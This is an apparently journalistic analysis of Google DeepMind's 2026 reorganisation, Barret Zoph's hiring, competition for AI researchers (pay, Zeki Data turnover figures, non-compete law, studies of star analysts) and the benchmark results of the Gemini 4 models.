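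Kavukcuoglu founded DeepMind's deep learning team and, according to Pichai, led the way on WaveNet, which generates speech, and DQN, which learned to play video games by reinforcement learning. Holger Mueller of Constellation Research, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Google reveals big shakeup in its AI teams as Jeff Dean leaves* (2026), undersold that record when he described Google as replacing a scientist with someone "who's a better manager than researcher". Mueller's broader point has more support, since a source told Reuters that the appointment was expected to make Gemini more product-oriented, and that Kavukcuoglu had already worked with Google's cloud business more directly than Hassabis had. According to Cai, leaders in that business hoped he would ease disputes with DeepMind over Google's scarce AI chips.

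### Discovery Loop and the Gemini co-leads

On the same day, Jeff Dean announced that he was leaving after 27 years to start a company called Discovery Loop. The company aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering, according to *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026). It is a public benefit corporation, which means it commits to a public purpose as well as to profit. Dean told the New York Times that being outside a public company let the founders make decisions that were not purely financial.

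Pichai's memo named Dean and Sanjay Ghemawat, another veteran Google engineer, as the company's founders. *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* (Constantin, 2026) pointed out that the company's website also listed Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. The four had come up with the idea only weeks earlier and had no staff or office. They no longer work on Gemini, but Alphabet is a founding investor in their company and will supply it with cloud computing. Google also plans to work with the company on a research framework for machine learning systems.

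Google said the Hassabis and Dean moves were unconnected, according to Axios. Their histories support this, since one had been developing for a year or more and the other for weeks. But Google presumably chose to announce them together, which made the day look worse. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5%, and there is no way to tell how much each move contributed to the fall.

All three technical co-leads of Gemini had now left or announced they were leaving. Constantin found that Dean's LinkedIn profile listed him as Gemini's overall co-technical lead and that Vinyals described himself on X as a Gemini co-lead. Shazeer had left in June. Sources differ on who counts as a co-lead. Cai called Dean and Vinyals the two original technical co-leads, which excludes Shazeer because he joined them later. The Straits Times called Kavukcuoglu the only co-lead still at the company, which would make him a fourth.

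The effect on Gemini is hard to judge from the departing leaders' titles. Dean had few direct reports and did not run a major division, according to Albergotti. Three of Cai's sources said that staff under some of the departing leaders had unusual freedom to do research not directly connected to training Gemini. Google did not immediately tell those teams what would happen to them or their projects.

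### The staff meeting of 6 August

Most DeepMind staff learned of the changes as the public did. The next day, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu held a meeting to reassure the whole unit. Three people with direct knowledge of the meeting told Cai that the two leaders promised day-to-day work would not change and said Kavukcuoglu would stay in charge of Gemini. Hassabis spoke about how AI could advance science and alter society, the subjects of his new job.

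Two of the sources said the leaders also announced that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into Google's corporate structure. Cai did not name the teams, and Google declined to answer his questions about structural changes.

DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported on 28 August that Google was moving DeepMind's AI responsibility team of roughly 90 people to its global affairs organisation in early September. The move brought the team closer to the company's lobbying and public policy work. Some people at Google worried that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also reported a concern that the team would lose access.

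This team may be one of those the leaders meant on 6 August, since it moved in the same direction within a month. But nobody has confirmed it, and "nontechnical" is an odd description of people who look for security threats in AI models. The other teams remain unidentified.

The transfer also reversed an earlier policy. In April 2024, Pichai announced in Google's *Building for our AI future* that Responsible AI teams would move into DeepMind to be closer to where the company built its models. It isn't clear how many of the same people moved both times. The reversal matters somewhat for post-training, because a team that checks for harmful behaviour will now answer to different managers from the people who train the model. The team's access to unreleased models matters more than who manages it, but the reports don't cover whether that access will stay the same.

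### London and California

Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London, where DeepMind began, to Google's headquarters in Mountain View. They also saw the loss of a separate chief executive as a step towards absorption into Google. One called it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend", and said many colleagues were upset. Another said the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

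A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London, that the company remained committed to its presence there, and that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Hassabis will work in Google's new London office.

The evidence favours the engineers' account of where Gemini's leaders work. Kavukcuoglu moved to Mountain View (in 2025 according to Cai, in 2026 according to Bloomberg), and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important coding effort, also moved there from Britain. The Straits Times described these moves as a deliberate attempt to end the problems of running the merged laboratory across two continents, which had slowed decisions and frustrated staff in both places. One of Cai's sources said that some leaders in London had lost influence over Gemini's technical direction. Google's statement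 that much of the leadership will remain in London can still be true, because the engineers' complaint was about who makes the decisions.

The evidence on independence is more mixed. Axios reported that some employees saw Kavukcuoglu's title as a sign that the unit had lost standing, because Hassabis had been a chief executive and his successor is only a senior vice president. However, Kavukcuoglu had held that rank for over a year, and both men reported to Pichai. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that Kavukcuoglu would have the final say on major decisions at DeepMind. His other job, as chief AI architect, is a better reason to expect less independence. He has to get Gemini into Google's products, so he would have to defend DeepMind's research against commercial demands that he is also responsible for meeting.

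In August, the engineers' fears about research autonomy were still mostly predictions. They had seen teams transferred and had heard nothing about the future of some projects, but no report described Google cancelling a line of research because of the reorganisation. DeepMind did dissolve the AlphaFold team, but before Hassabis stepped aside.

### What connects these changes with Zoph's appointment

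Neither Zoph's post nor Google's statement mentioned the reorganisation or presented him as anyone's replacement. The long Fortune and Reuters accounts of the upheaval don't name him either, but they appeared on 10 and 12 August, before his move was public.

Google linked Zoph to the Gemini team, which Kavukcuoglu oversees, so he works somewhere in Kavukcuoglu's organisation even if he reports to someone else. That organisation also includes the Gemini app team, which Pichai moved into DeepMind in October 2024. According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, the move was partly meant to make post-training more efficient by bringing the people who ran the app closer to those who trained the models. The August changes kept the two groups together, which should help Zoph in his job.

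Google has said nothing to indicate that Zoph has as much authority as the former co-leads, who were responsible for the technical direction of Gemini as a whole. But they did leave a gap to fill, and he had written papers with three of the people who had just left (Shazeer, Dean and Le).

A connection with the coding problem is more plausible, because reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to make a model better at coding, and Google had just admitted that its models needed to improve at it. But neither side has said that Zoph will work on coding, and his documented research at OpenAI was mostly on learning from human preferences.

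The three-week gap between the letter and Zoph's post is weak evidence that the reorganisation led to the hire. Senior appointments take time to arrange, and OpenAI said its January hiring of Zoph had been in the works for several weeks. If Google's talks with him took as long, they could easily have begun before 5 August. Zoph had been available since 19 June, Shazeer had left Gemini the same week, and Google already knew it was behind in coding. Kavukcuoglu was also already running Gemini by then, so Google might well have made the same hire if Hassabis had stayed.

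## How AI labs compete for researchers, and what a senior hire is worth

Reuters reported Zoph's move the same day because a handful of companies are bidding for the same small group of researchers, and each thinks the right person could noticeably improve its next model. The evidence for this is mixed, and research on other professions suggests that how much a hire helps depends a lot on where the person goes and who comes with them.

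### Why one person can matter

The most sought-after researchers have knowledge and skills that aren't captured in their papers or code. According to Axios, they can tell which lines of research are promising, they have run experiments on a huge scale, and they can persuade other scientists to join them. Because these researchers attract colleagues, one or two hires can bring in several more people, and a prominent departure can lead others to leave.

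华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on hiring in China, compares the technical part of this knowledge to a recipe that covers how large to make a model, how to mix the training data, which training route to take, and many smaller tricks. Teams work these out by trial and error, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan, sometimes over 100 million (about $14 million). Someone who remembers which experiments failed can save a new employer from paying to repeat them. One recruiter thought only about 200 people in China could lead large-scale pre-training.

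The same report credits specific gains to individual hires. ByteDance recruited Zhou Chang from Alibaba in 2024, and he reportedly helped it make the rapid progress on multimodal models that led to its popular Seedance model. Another researcher, whose case is closer to Zoph's, left the Chinese company Zhipu for its competitor Moonshot and worked mainly on post-training for coding agents, one of Zhipu's strengths. Neither example shows how the company would have done without the hire.

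宁 (2026) argues in *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* that employers base their offers on what they would lose if a competitor hired the person. Recruiters justify the sums by noting that a frontier model can cost over $100 million to train, so someone who improves the training method may save $10 million or more in computing.

A senior hire's value to a lab depends on how much better they are than the next-best candidate. Suppose a lab spends $500 million a year on reinforcement learning experiments, and one leader would save 10% of that while another would save 8%. The first is worth $10 million a year more than the second, so the lab should choose the second if the first asks for $20 million more. In practice nobody can estimate the two percentages this well, and a better model is worth more than the computing saved. A company with Google's budget also has little reason to be careful about pay.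 Google planned to spend up to $205 billion on equipment in 2026, and a $50 million package would be about 0.02% of that.

### The Zeki Data analysis

The day after Zoph's announcement, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by Zeki Data, a British company that sells information about technical staff. Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. It calculated each lab's arrivals-to-departures ratio, the number of people hired for each one who left in the same period.

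| Lab | Period of the ratio | Arrivals per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Second quarter of 2023 | About 12 | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | Third quarter of 2026 | About 2 | 27% |
| Meta | 2025 | 3 | Not reported |
| OpenAI | 2025 | 5.7 | 97% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | 22 | 152% |

(The growth rates are averages over several years, so DeepMind has only one.)

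DeepMind was still hiring more researchers and engineers than it lost. But its position in Europe, the Middle East and Africa had weakened. In 2022–23 it accounted for 49% of hiring there, and by 2025–26 for only 18.6%. Zeki found no steeper regional drop at any other major lab. Of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind over the previous year, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

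Zoph probably isn't in these figures. Zeki compiled them in August, and Zoph didn't announce his move until the 26th. Zeki also excluded managers and executives, so it may never count a vice president of research. Shazeer was a vice president of engineering when he left Google, so he may be missing from the departures for the same reason.

The labs' ratios are not fully comparable. DeepMind's latest ratio covers only the part of one 2026 quarter that had passed when Zeki collected the data, while the other labs' ratios cover all of 2025. If ratios fell across the industry between those periods, DeepMind compares better with the other labs than the table shows.

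The ratio also depends on how fast a lab is growing. Suppose two labs each have 100 researchers and lose ten in a year. The first grows by 20%, so it must hire 30 people, and its ratio is 3 to 1. The second grows by 120%, so it must hire 130, and its ratio is 13 to 1, even though researchers at both labs were equally likely to leave. Some of the gap between DeepMind and Anthropic must come from this effect.

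The merger of DeepMind and Google Brain may also have inflated DeepMind's ratio for 2023. Google announced it in April 2023, at the start of the quarter for which Zeki reports 12 to 1. If Brain researchers then changed the employer on their public profiles, Zeki may have counted some of them as new hires. Nolan's article doesn't explain how Zeki handled the merger.

Zeki also reported a net loss in large language models and multimodal systems, because 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind in the past year specialised in them, against 15.6% of those who joined. If DeepMind hired 200 people and lost 100, in line with its latest ratio, about 31 of the joiners and 19 of the leavers would be specialists, a gain of 12. The number of specialists would have fallen only if DeepMind had hired fewer than about 1.23 people for each one who left. Zeki's "net loss" is therefore a loss of share, and the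 number of specialists may well have grown. These data can't show whether the specialists who left were better or more senior than those who joined.

The number of people DeepMind hired in Europe, the Middle East and Africa may have fallen much less sharply than its share of hires there. According to Zeki, hiring across the sector grew by about 23% a year from 2022. If hiring in the region grew at that rate, for every 100 hires in 2022–23 there were about 186 three years later. DeepMind's part would have gone from 49 of the 100 to about 35 of the 186.

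宁 cites figures from People in AI, another source of talent data, in which Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. That is slightly less than one arrival per departure, compared with three in Zeki's count. The two counts may cover different months, and Zeki's includes engineers as well as research scientists, but they differ so much that a small difference between two labs' ratios means little.

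宁 also treats a median stay of only 0.8 years among Anthropic's researchers as a sign of high turnover. Growth alone could explain that figure, because the same data show Anthropic's research staff growing by about 150% in a year. If a lab grows from 100 researchers to 250 in a year without losing anyone, 150 of them have been there for less than a year, so the median stay is below one year.

Even with these corrections, DeepMind seems to have a harder time attracting and keeping researchers than it used to. Employees again told Nolan about better offers elsewhere and low morale. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, also linked the decline to stricter publication rules that the Financial Times reported in April 2025, including a six-month embargo on some papers. DeepMind's two ratios are three years apart, so they can't show whether people began leaving faster after the rules changed.

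Some researchers also disliked the lab's growing focus on Gemini. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". Product work is less likely to bother Zoph, who ran post-training for ChatGPT and came to Google to work on Gemini.

Other labs attract researchers with more than money. Fortune (2025) described a report by the investment firm SignalFire in which Anthropic's employees praised the company's intellectual discussion, flexible working and freedom for researchers. Fortune added that Anthropic's commitment to safety and the popularity of its Claude models among programmers may have helped too.

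### Salaries and shares

Zoph's pay is not public. The figures for other people measure very different things, so they give only a rough idea of the market.

| Amount | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| $345,000 | DeepMind's staff cost per employee, around 2014 | Newspaper estimate |
| Over $700,000 a year | Packages for top software engineers, around 2023 | One report |
| About $2.8 million a year | Top packages for AI specialists in China, 2026 | Chinese press report |
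| $106,920 a month | Anthropic's average cost per employee, third quarter of 2026 | Company filing |
| Up to $100 million | Meta's offers to leading researchers, 2025 | Press reports; Meta denied that they were signing bonuses |

The first two figures come from *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which links the second to a jump in pay that came with ChatGPT's rise. The Chinese figure comes from ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). It may be too low for the highest-paid people, since 华尔街见闻 reported that a few people in each company's model team earned over 100 million yuan a year, about five times that figure.

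Anthropic's figure is the most reliable because it comes from the documents for its planned stock market listing. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, calculated an average equivalent to about $1.3 million per employee a year. That average covers all employees, so it doesn't show what a researcher earns, and a few very large share awards could raise it well above what most people receive.

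The size of Meta's offers is harder to establish. According to 宁, OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly confirmed in 2025 that Meta was making offers to researchers, and Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann said the offers were real and cheap compared with the value such people create. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined different kinds of pay. All three could be right if $100 million was the total value of a package, mostly in shares paid out over several years.

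Companies usually hand over shares in stages, known as vesting, and anyone who leaves early loses the rest. A researcher who is granted $40 million in shares over four years and leaves after two loses $20 million. Google has had to weaken this incentive to stay. Kahn (2026) reported in *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* that some DeepMind researchers have received special stock options that vest faster than usual. If the same $40 million vested over two years, the researcher would receive $20 million a year instead of $10 million, which competes better with Meta's offers, but could leave after two years with all of it.

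Large pay packages don't always keep researchers for long. Kabir reported that one researcher left Meta in September 2026 after a year, despite a recruitment package reportedly worth more than $1 billion.

OpenAI and Anthropic can offer shares that may rise a lot when the companies go public. Suppose a researcher receives $10 million in shares when a company is worth $500 billion. If it lists at $1.5 trillion, the figure Kabir mentioned as a possible value for Anthropic, the shares are worth $30 million, ignoring tax and any new shares the company has issued. Alphabet would have to triple in value to match this, which is much harder for a company of its size. But Google's employees can sell their vested shares on any trading day, whereas employees of a private company have to wait for the listing or an occasional sale that the company arranges.

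Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company has applied to list on the Nasdaq. It also describes Class E shares for employees, but these carry only limited votes and no right to money, so any gain for employees will come from their other shares. In June, Kahn expected OpenAI to list within months, but by late October Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected it to list in 2027.

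Zoph's move doesn't fit this pattern. He left a company that was preparing to go public for one that has been public since 2004, so the prospect of a listing can't explain why he chose Google.

### Non-compete clauses in California and Britain

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. OpenAI, Anthropic, Thinking Machines and Google are all headquartered in California, where section 16600 of the Business and Professions Code voids nearly all such clauses. The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since January 2024, state law has also barred employers from trying to enforce a void clause that an employee signed outside California.

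California law doesn't let employers stop a person from using general skill and experience at a competitor, which is why OpenAI could announce that it had hired Zoph on the day Thinking Machines dismissed him. Employers can still sue someone who takes trade secrets, but in AI research it is hard to separate those from experience. A file of training settings belongs to the employer, but a researcher who leaves after two years will still remember which experiments failed.

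British courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it protects a legitimate business interest, such as confidential information, and goes no further than is reasonably necessary. In *Tillman v Egon Zehnder* (2019), the Supreme Court removed a few words that made a six-month clause too broad and upheld the rest. The government proposed a three-month limit in 2023 and began consulting on wider reform, including a possible ban, in November 2025.

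Business Insider reported in April 2025 that DeepMind had used noncompete clauses of up to a year for some staff in Britain and had paid them while they waited. Much of what a researcher knows about a model will be out of date after a year. Such clauses could also distort Zeki's figures, since a researcher in London might leave DeepMind in one year and appear at Anthropic only in the next. Google has been moving Gemini's leadership to California, but a company has reason to be careful about such a move because the law there makes staff easier to hire away.

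### Noam Shazeer's return and departure

Shazeer is the closest comparison with Zoph. The two co-wrote the Switch Transformers paper at Google, and each left, co-founded a company and came back. Shazeer helped build LaMDA, an early Google chatbot, in 2021. According to Kahn, he first left Google in frustration because it was slow to turn LaMDA into a product it could sell. He then founded the chatbot company Character.AI with Daniel de Freitas, who had also worked on LaMDA.

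In August 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that required Shazeer to return, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal*. Several of his researchers came with him. Google also received a non-exclusive licence to use Character.AI's technology, and Character.AI remained a separate company. This was an acqui-hire, in which a company pays mainly to obtain another company's staff. Nvidia made a similar deal in June 2026 for the team behind Essential AI. 宁 warns that such deals can leave ordinary employees with worthless options, because the buyer takes the people it wants without buying the company.

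Google made Shazeer a vice president of engineering and a technical co-lead of Gemini. Neowin's *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer is leaving for OpenAI* (2026) reported that Google had fallen behind OpenAI and Anthropic when he returned. In June 2026, Kahn found that Google's best models often ranked outside the top five in performance. Neither fact measures Shazeer's contribution, because many people work on Gemini and competitors were improving too.

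Shazeer announced on 17 June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI, according to Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* (2026). He had stayed 22 months. The $2.7 billion payment comes to about $123 million a month, which overstates the price of his work because the payment also covered the licence and the other researchers. Kahn wrote that Shazeer is thought to have made hundreds of millions of dollars from the deal.

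Shazeer leads research on model architecture at OpenAI, according to eWeek. He called the decision difficult and said he was proud of the team at Google, but he hasn't publicly explained why he left. Kahn doubted that money was the reason, because Shazeer was already very rich. Current and former employees told Kahn that Google was bureaucratic and averse to risk. The same complaint appears in a leaked memo that Kahn said Shazeer is thought to have written before he first left Google.

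Kahn also wrote that news of Shazeer's and John Jumper's departures sent Google's shares down more than 5% the following Monday. Fortune was reporting a worldwide fall in share prices at the same time, which it attributed to the US Federal Reserve. The departures therefore can't account for the whole drop, which makes it a poor basis for estimating what either researcher was worth.

Google didn't need a deal like the one for Shazeer to hire Zoph, who had already left OpenAI, and Zoph's job is narrower than Shazeer's was. Google therefore probably paid far less and has less to lose if he leaves early. Zoph's last two jobs lasted about 20 months combined, slightly less than Shazeer's second stay at Google.

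### Whether star employees keep their performance

Employers who pay these sums assume that people will perform as well in a new job as they did in the old one. The best-known tests of this assumption come from Wall Street, where security analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. *The Risky Business of Hiring Stars* (Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria, 2004) reported a study of 1,052 star analysts at 78 American investment banks from 1988 to 1996.

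They defined a star as anyone in the annual rankings of *Institutional Investor* magazine. The magazine asked professional money managers to score analysts on six criteria, including earnings estimates and stock selection, and ranked the best four in each industry. Fewer than 5% of analysts made the list. The researchers compared the rankings before and after job changes and interviewed 86 analysts and their supervisors.

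Analysts were good subjects for the question because little else changed when they switched employers. They usually stayed in New York, covered the same industry and advised the same investors, so a fall in their ranking probably had something to do with the new employer. The team interviewed people on Wall Street, and 85% of them believed that analysts' performance didn't depend on their employer.

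The results didn't support that belief. In the year after a move, 46% of the analysts did poorly. Performance fell by about 20% on average and had not recovered five years later. About 36% of the analysts left the new bank within three years, and another 29% left in the next two. The more jobs an analyst had held, the more likely they were to leave again. The hiring banks' share prices fell by an average of 0.74% when they announced a star's arrival.

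These averages hide large differences between kinds of move, which Groysberg, Lee and Nanda (2008), in *Can They Take It With Them?*, set out:

| Type of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the largest declines |
| Alone, without colleagues | Among the largest declines |
| To a firm with similar capabilities | A decline lasting two years |
| To a firm with stronger capabilities | No significant decline |
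| With other members of the team | No significant decline |

Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria concluded that a good part of a star's performance depends on the employer's resources and on skills useful only there. One analyst who had left Merrill Lynch for a smaller bank told them of spending three days trying to get information that an assistant at Merrill could have found in under an hour.

The decline may also have another explanation. Analysts reach the top of a ranking partly through luck, which tends not to last, and an analyst in first place can't rise any further, so some decline would follow a very good year even without a job change. The researchers compared movers with stars who stayed, which deals with much of this problem but not all of it, since analysts may choose to move when they suspect that their best years are over. But if that were the whole explanation, it would be odd for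 analysts who moved with their teams to show no significant decline.

Hiring a star can also hurt colleagues' performance. IESE Insight described a later study in which existing analysts' stock recommendations became less profitable after a star arrived. The decline was larger when the newcomer had higher status, and smaller for analysts who already had high status. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria thought resentment was one cause, because companies often gave newcomers resources that they denied to equally good existing staff.

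### How far the findings apply to AI labs

AI researchers probably depend on their employers even more than analysts do. They need thousands of processors, software to run them, large datasets and colleagues who understand all three. Training a large model is also highly collaborative. Image Reports quoted Groysberg as saying, based on his studies of analysts and American football players, that stars whose jobs require collaboration struggle to maintain their performance after a move.

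In Zoph's case, the type of move matters more than the average result. DeepMind has at least as much computing power and money behind it as OpenAI, so he moved to an employer with similar or stronger capabilities. In the research, such moves were followed by a temporary decline in performance or none. But neither he nor Google mentioned any colleagues coming with him, and people who moved alone did worse. He knows Google from his earlier years there, but his main co-authors from that time have left. Even a two-year decline would be serious, because an AI model can be out of date within months.

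A new hire may also bring an AI lab knowledge that hundreds of its existing researchers can use, such as which training method stops working at a large scale, whereas a bank that hired an analyst mostly got that analyst's own reports. The lab as a whole could then do better even if the newcomer's own performance fell, and the analyst studies would not measure that benefit. But this knowledge goes out of date, and Zoph spent the first half of 2026 on OpenAI's enterprise business and not, as far as anyone has reported, on training its models.

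The analyst study's measure of success is the hardest part to apply to AI labs. *Institutional Investor* ranked individual analysts every year, but nobody publishes such a ranking for people who manage post-training. A manager's effect is also harder to separate from the team's than an analyst's, and Google already had a large Gemini team before Zoph arrived. Groysberg, Nanda and Nohria warned against generalising too far from analysts, although they had informally noticed the same decline in performance among chief executives, researchers and software developers.

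## Gemini after the appointment

Google released four Gemini 4 models in the twelve weeks after Zoph announced his move, and in late October one of them had the highest score on a leading independent index. No public evidence connects Zoph with any of them. He promised more news in his August post, but no later statement, interview, paper or model credit is known to describe his work on Gemini.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who runs Google DeepMind, signed the company's posts about the first and third of the new models. Anca Dragan and Raluca Ada Popa signed *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), the post about the first model's safety. Zoph may still have contributed, since managers at his level seldom write publicly about the models they are working on. But there is much less evidence of his role than there is for his time at OpenAI, whose credits for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o1 give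 at least a rough idea of what he did.

### The releases and their scores

In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced the first model on 30 September and described it as built for coding, office work and cyber defence. Google initially gave it only to selected users. It came out before Gemini 3.5 Pro, which Google had promised for June.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days after Zoph's announcement |
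|---|---|---|
| Argon appears on a public test site under another name | 15 September | 20 |
| Google announces Argon | 30 September | 35 |
| Google opens Argon to everyone | 13 October | 48 |
| Google announces Carbon | 28 October | 63 |
| Google announces Hydrogen, a faster and cheaper model | 12 November | 78 |
| Google releases Neon | 18 November | 84 |

The most useful independent results come from Artificial Analysis, the testing firm that had ranked Google's models behind several competitors in August. Its Intelligence Index combines many tests into one score. According to Artificial Analysis's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 53, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above the smaller Flash line, had scored 30. Argon generated more than twice as many tokens per task as GPT-6 Astra to get the same score.

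Four weeks later, Carbon scored 59 and took first place, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). This was about nine points higher than Argon, which scored about 50 on the same version of the index. The firm had introduced that version only the day before, and Argon's original score, from the older version, was six points below Carbon's.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gave Neon a score of 61, one point more than Carbon had by then. That put it third, behind newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neon got the extra point at a higher effort setting, which lets the model work on a task for longer. At the setting used for Carbon, the two models scored the same and Neon cost less than half as much per task. Neon also produces about 110 tokens a second, compared with 57 for Carbon, so it is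 mainly an improvement in price and speed.

Google's progress in coding is more striking, because weak coding reportedly delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests whether an agent can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer, Argon scored 57%, compared with about 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. In October, Carbon came second on the firm's index of coding agents with 59 points, three behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

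Neon also scored 59 on the coding index in November, but the October and November scores are probably not comparable. The November article lists Carbon at 55 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 58, about four points lower each than in October, presumably because the firm had changed the test or its scoring. On the same basis, Neon scored three or four points higher than Carbon and about the same as the best Anthropic models, at roughly half their cost per task or less.

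The Gemini 4 models are also unusually likely to decline a question rather than answer it wrongly. Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge on which a model can answer or decline. The firm's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model doesn't answer correctly. Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. For every 100 questions, it answered 58 correctly and about 5 wrongly, and declined 37. Argon's figures work out at 48 right, 2 wrong and 50 declined. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 both had a hallucination rate of 50%.

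Carbon gave about three more wrong answers than Argon per 100 questions but ten more right ones, so its higher hallucination rate is less of a setback than it looks. How often a model declines to answer depends heavily on post-training.

### Doubts about the scores

Google compared Argon with its competitors on 18 tests. Argon came first in 12 and tied for first in another, according to 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家* (2026), whose headline likened the model to a student who is good at exams. It did best in finance, law and other office work. It also led DeepSWE, a test of long software projects, with 77.9% against about 74% for each of its two main competitors, but on another such test, FrontierSWE, it was 10.5 percentage points behind GPT-6 Astra. A company chooses which tests to publish, so the number of first places matters less than the two software results, which show how much Argon's ranking depends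 on the test.

The day after the announcement, *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance* (Schoon, 2026) covered a report that Gemini 4 struggled in real-world use despite its scores. Google defended the model's performance. *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Carbon并登顶Artificial Analysis智能指数，Alphabet三季度自由现金流为负* (虎嗅网, 2026) reported that developers found Carbon two to four times slower than Argon, and that Google at first gave Carbon only to a small number of cybersecurity organisations and partners.

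Ranks on the index also change quickly. 虎嗅网 pointed out that a Gemini model had shared first place as recently as April, when Zoph was still at OpenAI. Google then fell behind, returned to the top on 28 October and was third by 18 November. The lead can change within months depending on who released a model most recently, so Zoph's appointment isn't needed to explain Google's recovery.

### What Zoph had time to influence

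The day counts are upper limits, because Zoph announced the job on 26 August and may have started later. They rule out any large role for him in Argon. Google had said by the start of August that it was already training Gemini 4, and 字母榜 reported that Argon used the largest pre-training run in the company's history. Google confirmed that a model labelled "3.8 Flash" on LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from competing models, was Argon. It appeared there on 15 September, only 20 days after Zoph's announcement, and already performed close to GPT-6 Astra, so the team must have finished pre-training and most of post-training by then.

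Safety testing took some of the remaining time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control, and outsiders ran separate tests for several of these. Testers need a version close to the finished model, so a team can't keep making large changes until the release date.

Older models took much longer to get from pre-training to release. GPT-4 finished pre-training in August 2022 and came out seven months later, in March 2023. Laboratories now work faster, and a reinforcement learning run can be short. The 100,000 GPU-hour run described earlier would take 100 hours, or about four days, on 1,000 GPUs. Building the tasks and graders for such a run takes longer, and so does evaluating the resulting model.

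It is harder to rule out that Zoph contributed to Carbon and Neon. He joined OpenAI in September 2022, and ChatGPT came out 61 to 90 days later, on 30 November. OpenAI still listed him among the project's core contributors. Carbon came out 63 days after DeepMind announced his appointment and Neon 84 days after, so a similar contribution would have been possible. However, he joined OpenAI as a technical lead on a small team adapting an existing model. A new vice president at Google has to learn how a much larger organisation works, and other people had probably planned the autumn's training runs before he arrived.

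It would help to know whether Carbon came from the same pre-trained model as Argon. If it did, most of the nine-point gain between them would have come from post-training, which is Zoph's field. The two have the same standard price per token, which suggests a similar size, but Carbon's slower output could mean it is larger. Even if the gain came from post-training, that would not show whose work produced it.

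### Why Gemini improved

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reported that Google's internal measure of AI capability had been rising at a steady rate, and that Argon scored above the trend. Google attributed this to more computing power and more investment in the organisation. The explanation fits Argon's record pre-training run and Google's enormous spending on equipment, but it is very broad, since "organisational investment" could include hiring, a change of managers or moving staff onto coding.

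In the same account, Google said that AI was not yet noticeably speeding up its own development. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In the headings of its safety report, Google likewise said there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved in the parts AI had begun to automate.

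Kavukcuoglu emphasized automation more in an interview published on 29 November. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, November 2026) reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains.

These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Suppose coding takes up a fifth of the time needed to develop a model, and AI makes it three times as fast. Coding then takes about 7% of the original development time instead of 20%, so the whole project takes 87% as long as before, a speedup of only about 15%. People who write code all day would still notice a dramatic change. The October account was also about Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu was speaking after Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon had come out, and AI tools may have helped more with those.

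Google's October report assessed whether its models had reached dangerous levels of capability, including in automated AI research, and a company has some reason to give a modest answer to that question. The head of a laboratory that had just released four models in seven weeks had more reason to make its methods sound powerful. Neither source gives a figure for automation's share of Gemini's improvement, so nobody outside Google can say how large it was.

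Reinforcement learning is a third explanation, and it overlaps with the others because larger training runs need more computing power. It probably explains much of the improvement in coding, where programs can check the results. But this work began before Zoph arrived. One contributor had been working on reinforcement learning for Gemini since March 2026, and Rafael Rafailov, another former Thinking Machines researcher, also worked on it. Rafailov is best known for direct preference optimisation, a 2023 method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. Google's Code Strike team was also already working on coding.

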